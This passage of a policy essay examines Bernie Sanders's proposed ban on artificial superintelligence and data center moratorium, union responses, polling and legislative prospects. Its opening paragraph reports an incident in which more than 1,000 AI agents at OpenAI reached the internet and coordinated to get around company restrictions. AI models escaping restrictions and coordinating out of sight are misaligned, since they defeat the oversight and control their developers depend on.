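Sanders bases his case on accidents that have already happened. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office described an incident in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. His office also noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards. Sanders wants to turn those promises into law.

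Some people who build AI agree with him. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the AP that a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also supported the bill.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people would want to prevent the second kind, but the first arguably includes AI that is already on sale, since current models match or beat most people at mathematics, programming and many kinds of writing. The new department would also supervise the destruction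 of superintelligence, so a company could not be sure whether the bill banned its current products or only future ones.

Critics can also repeat the objection about China. Sanders has a somewhat better reply here than he does on the moratorium, because the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But it would still bind American companies before anyone else had agreed to anything.

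On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare an emergency, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. She reported that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

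### Where unions disagree

Sanders opened the April press conference by calling for the moratorium, and Axios described the event as part of his effort to win one. Published accounts do not quote any of the six union leaders endorsing his bill by name. Nelson came closest when she said "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place". A moratorium follows the same reasoning, even if she was not talking about data centers.

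The others asked for conditions on AI rather than a halt. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". She wanted unions to win protections in contracts and Congress to pass comprehensive safeguards. Fain said AI would have to work for the working class or not at all. Weingarten wanted national guardrails and complained that the Trump administration was blocking states from setting their own. Pringle said robots could not replace teachers.

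Shuler has a particular reason to be careful. The AFL-CIO includes most of the construction unions, which have often supported data centers at local hearings because a large one can employ hundreds of their members for a year or more. She also began her career in the electricians' union, whose members wire data centers.

Those members would lose work under the moratorium because the bill stops projects already under way. An electrician halfway through a two-year job would lose the second year. Sanders tried to meet the unions' concerns by requiring union jobs, apprenticeships and project labor agreements (which set pay and conditions for everyone on a building site) at data centers built after the moratorium. But the bill provides no money for people who lose work during it. Those workers could fairly make Fain's complaint about NAFTA, that politicians were sacrificing their jobs for a benefit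 somebody else would get later.

Adding wage replacement for construction workers would be an obvious improvement. It would let Sanders show how he thinks the country should treat people who lose their jobs because of a decision made in the public interest.

Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, who has moved closer to Trump since he rallied with Sanders in 2022, has called for a federal rule requiring a human safety driver in every robotaxi, Axios reported. This would protect drivers much more directly than a data center moratorium, which would leave Waymo's existing cars on the road. The rule would also remove most of the reason to run a robotaxi, since the company would still have to pay a driver. In 2023 and 2024, California's governor vetoed Teamster-backed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks.

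Some of the same unions also work with AI companies. In 2025 the AFT announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AFL-CIO has partnered with Microsoft since 2023 on training and on letting workers comment on new technology. Weingarten sees no contradiction between teaching people to use AI and demanding rules for it, and there isn't necessarily one, since teachers will encounter AI in their classrooms whatever Congress does. But a union that relies on AI companies to fund a program could lose that money if it joins a campaign to stop them from building.

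These differences mostly follow from the work each union's members do. Electricians lose work immediately if data center construction stops, while flight attendants and nurses lose little. The 32-hour week divides unions less because employers bear its costs.

None of the four bills would make it easier to form a union or require employers to bargain over AI. For that, Sanders relies on the PRO Act, which he has sponsored in the Senate. The omission is a little surprising because much of his rally speech was about rebuilding unions. A right to bargain over automation would fit naturally in the moratorium bill, which already lists what Congress must do for workers before construction can resume.

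### What the polls show

Sanders often says that the public is ahead of Congress on AI. Polls support him on people's worries, but they provide much less evidence about his remedies. In the table, the Blue Rose Research results come from the April op-ed on his office's website, the Quinnipiac result from The New Republic, the Gallup and Politico results from Giella, and the last result from Takano's office, in *Rep. Takano's 32-Hour Workweek Bill Popular with Likely Voters* (2024).

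| Pollster | Question, in paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Are you concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses? | 79% concerned |
| Blue Rose Research | Are you concerned that you or a family member will lose a job in the next year? | 56% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University | Will AI do more harm or more good in your life? | 55% harm, 34% good |
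| Gallup | Do you support or oppose building AI data centers in your area? | 70% oppose |
| Politico | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two in three say at least moderate |
| Data for Progress | Do you support moving from a 40-hour to a 32-hour week? | 57% support |

The 79 percent figure is the most relevant to his argument about jobs, but concern that the government has no plan is easy to share, whether someone wants retraining, a moratorium or just a clearer statement from the White House. The 56 percent in the second row may include people worried about a recession or a struggling employer, because the question as Sanders reports it does not mention AI. Blue Rose Research works mainly for Democrats, and Data for Progress is a liberal firm.

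Gallup's 70 percent is a large majority, and nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed, but Gallup measured opposition to a data center nearby. Many people would object to a prison or a power station near their home without wanting a national ban on building them. The ballot measures are stronger evidence because voters knew their answers would have consequences, but those measures were also local.

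The Quinnipiac poll may matter most for Sanders's strategy, because a majority of Republicans also expected AI to do more harm than good. Opposition to AI crosses party lines more fully than support for unions does.

### Sharing a stage with Steve Bannon

Sanders has tried to use that overlap. On 15 September 2026 he spoke at the "Pro-Human Assembly", a conference on AI in Washington. Shuler, Weingarten and SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland also spoke, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser; Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee; and Amy Kremer, who helped organize the 6 January 2021 rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol.

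The World Socialist Web Site condemned Sanders and the union leaders for attending the conference. *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) argued that they were making the far right respectable and leading workers' anger in a reactionary direction. It also objected to the organizer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Although the conference denounced oligarchs, the institute started with $10 million from Elon Musk and later received about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum.

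The criticism about money is fair, although a donation from 2015 doesn't show that Musk controls the institute now. The criticism about Bannon is harder to judge. Sanders can't pass anything without some Republican votes, and he has said that AI cuts across party lines. He can oppose data centers with Bannon without agreeing with him about immigration.

The risk is greater for the union leaders, because they represent many immigrants and Blackburn has promised mass deportations. They could defend the alliance well if it produced a law that protected their members. The assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organizations, which plans to lobby state legislatures from January 2027. Until the coalition wins something, the main effect of the conference is publicity, as much for Bannon as for the unions.

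### What could pass in 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. All four of Sanders's bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. According to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026), he plans to reintroduce the pause on advanced AI and the ban on superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

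Gioino expects Sanders to return as chairman of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. He could then hold hearings on AI and jobs and call company executives to testify. The committee also handles laws on working hours, so he could bring the 32-hour bill to a vote there. When he last chaired it, in 2024, he held a hearing on a 32-hour week, but the bill went no further. Other committees would handle the superintelligence ban and the tax on AI stock.

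Beyond that, a majority does not help him much, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and until January 2029 Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, can veto anything that passes. Many Democrats are also nervous. Faiz Shakir, one of Sanders's advisers, told The New Republic that AI companies had let politicians know they would spend heavily against anyone who opposed them. After his meeting with Altman, Sanders said the companies "have a gun at our heads".

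Public ownership may have the best chance of becoming law in some form, because Trump and Altman both accept the principle. They would probably want a much smaller stake than 50 percent, and perhaps one without voting rights. Americans might then get a small payment from AI companies but no say in whether those companies replace workers.
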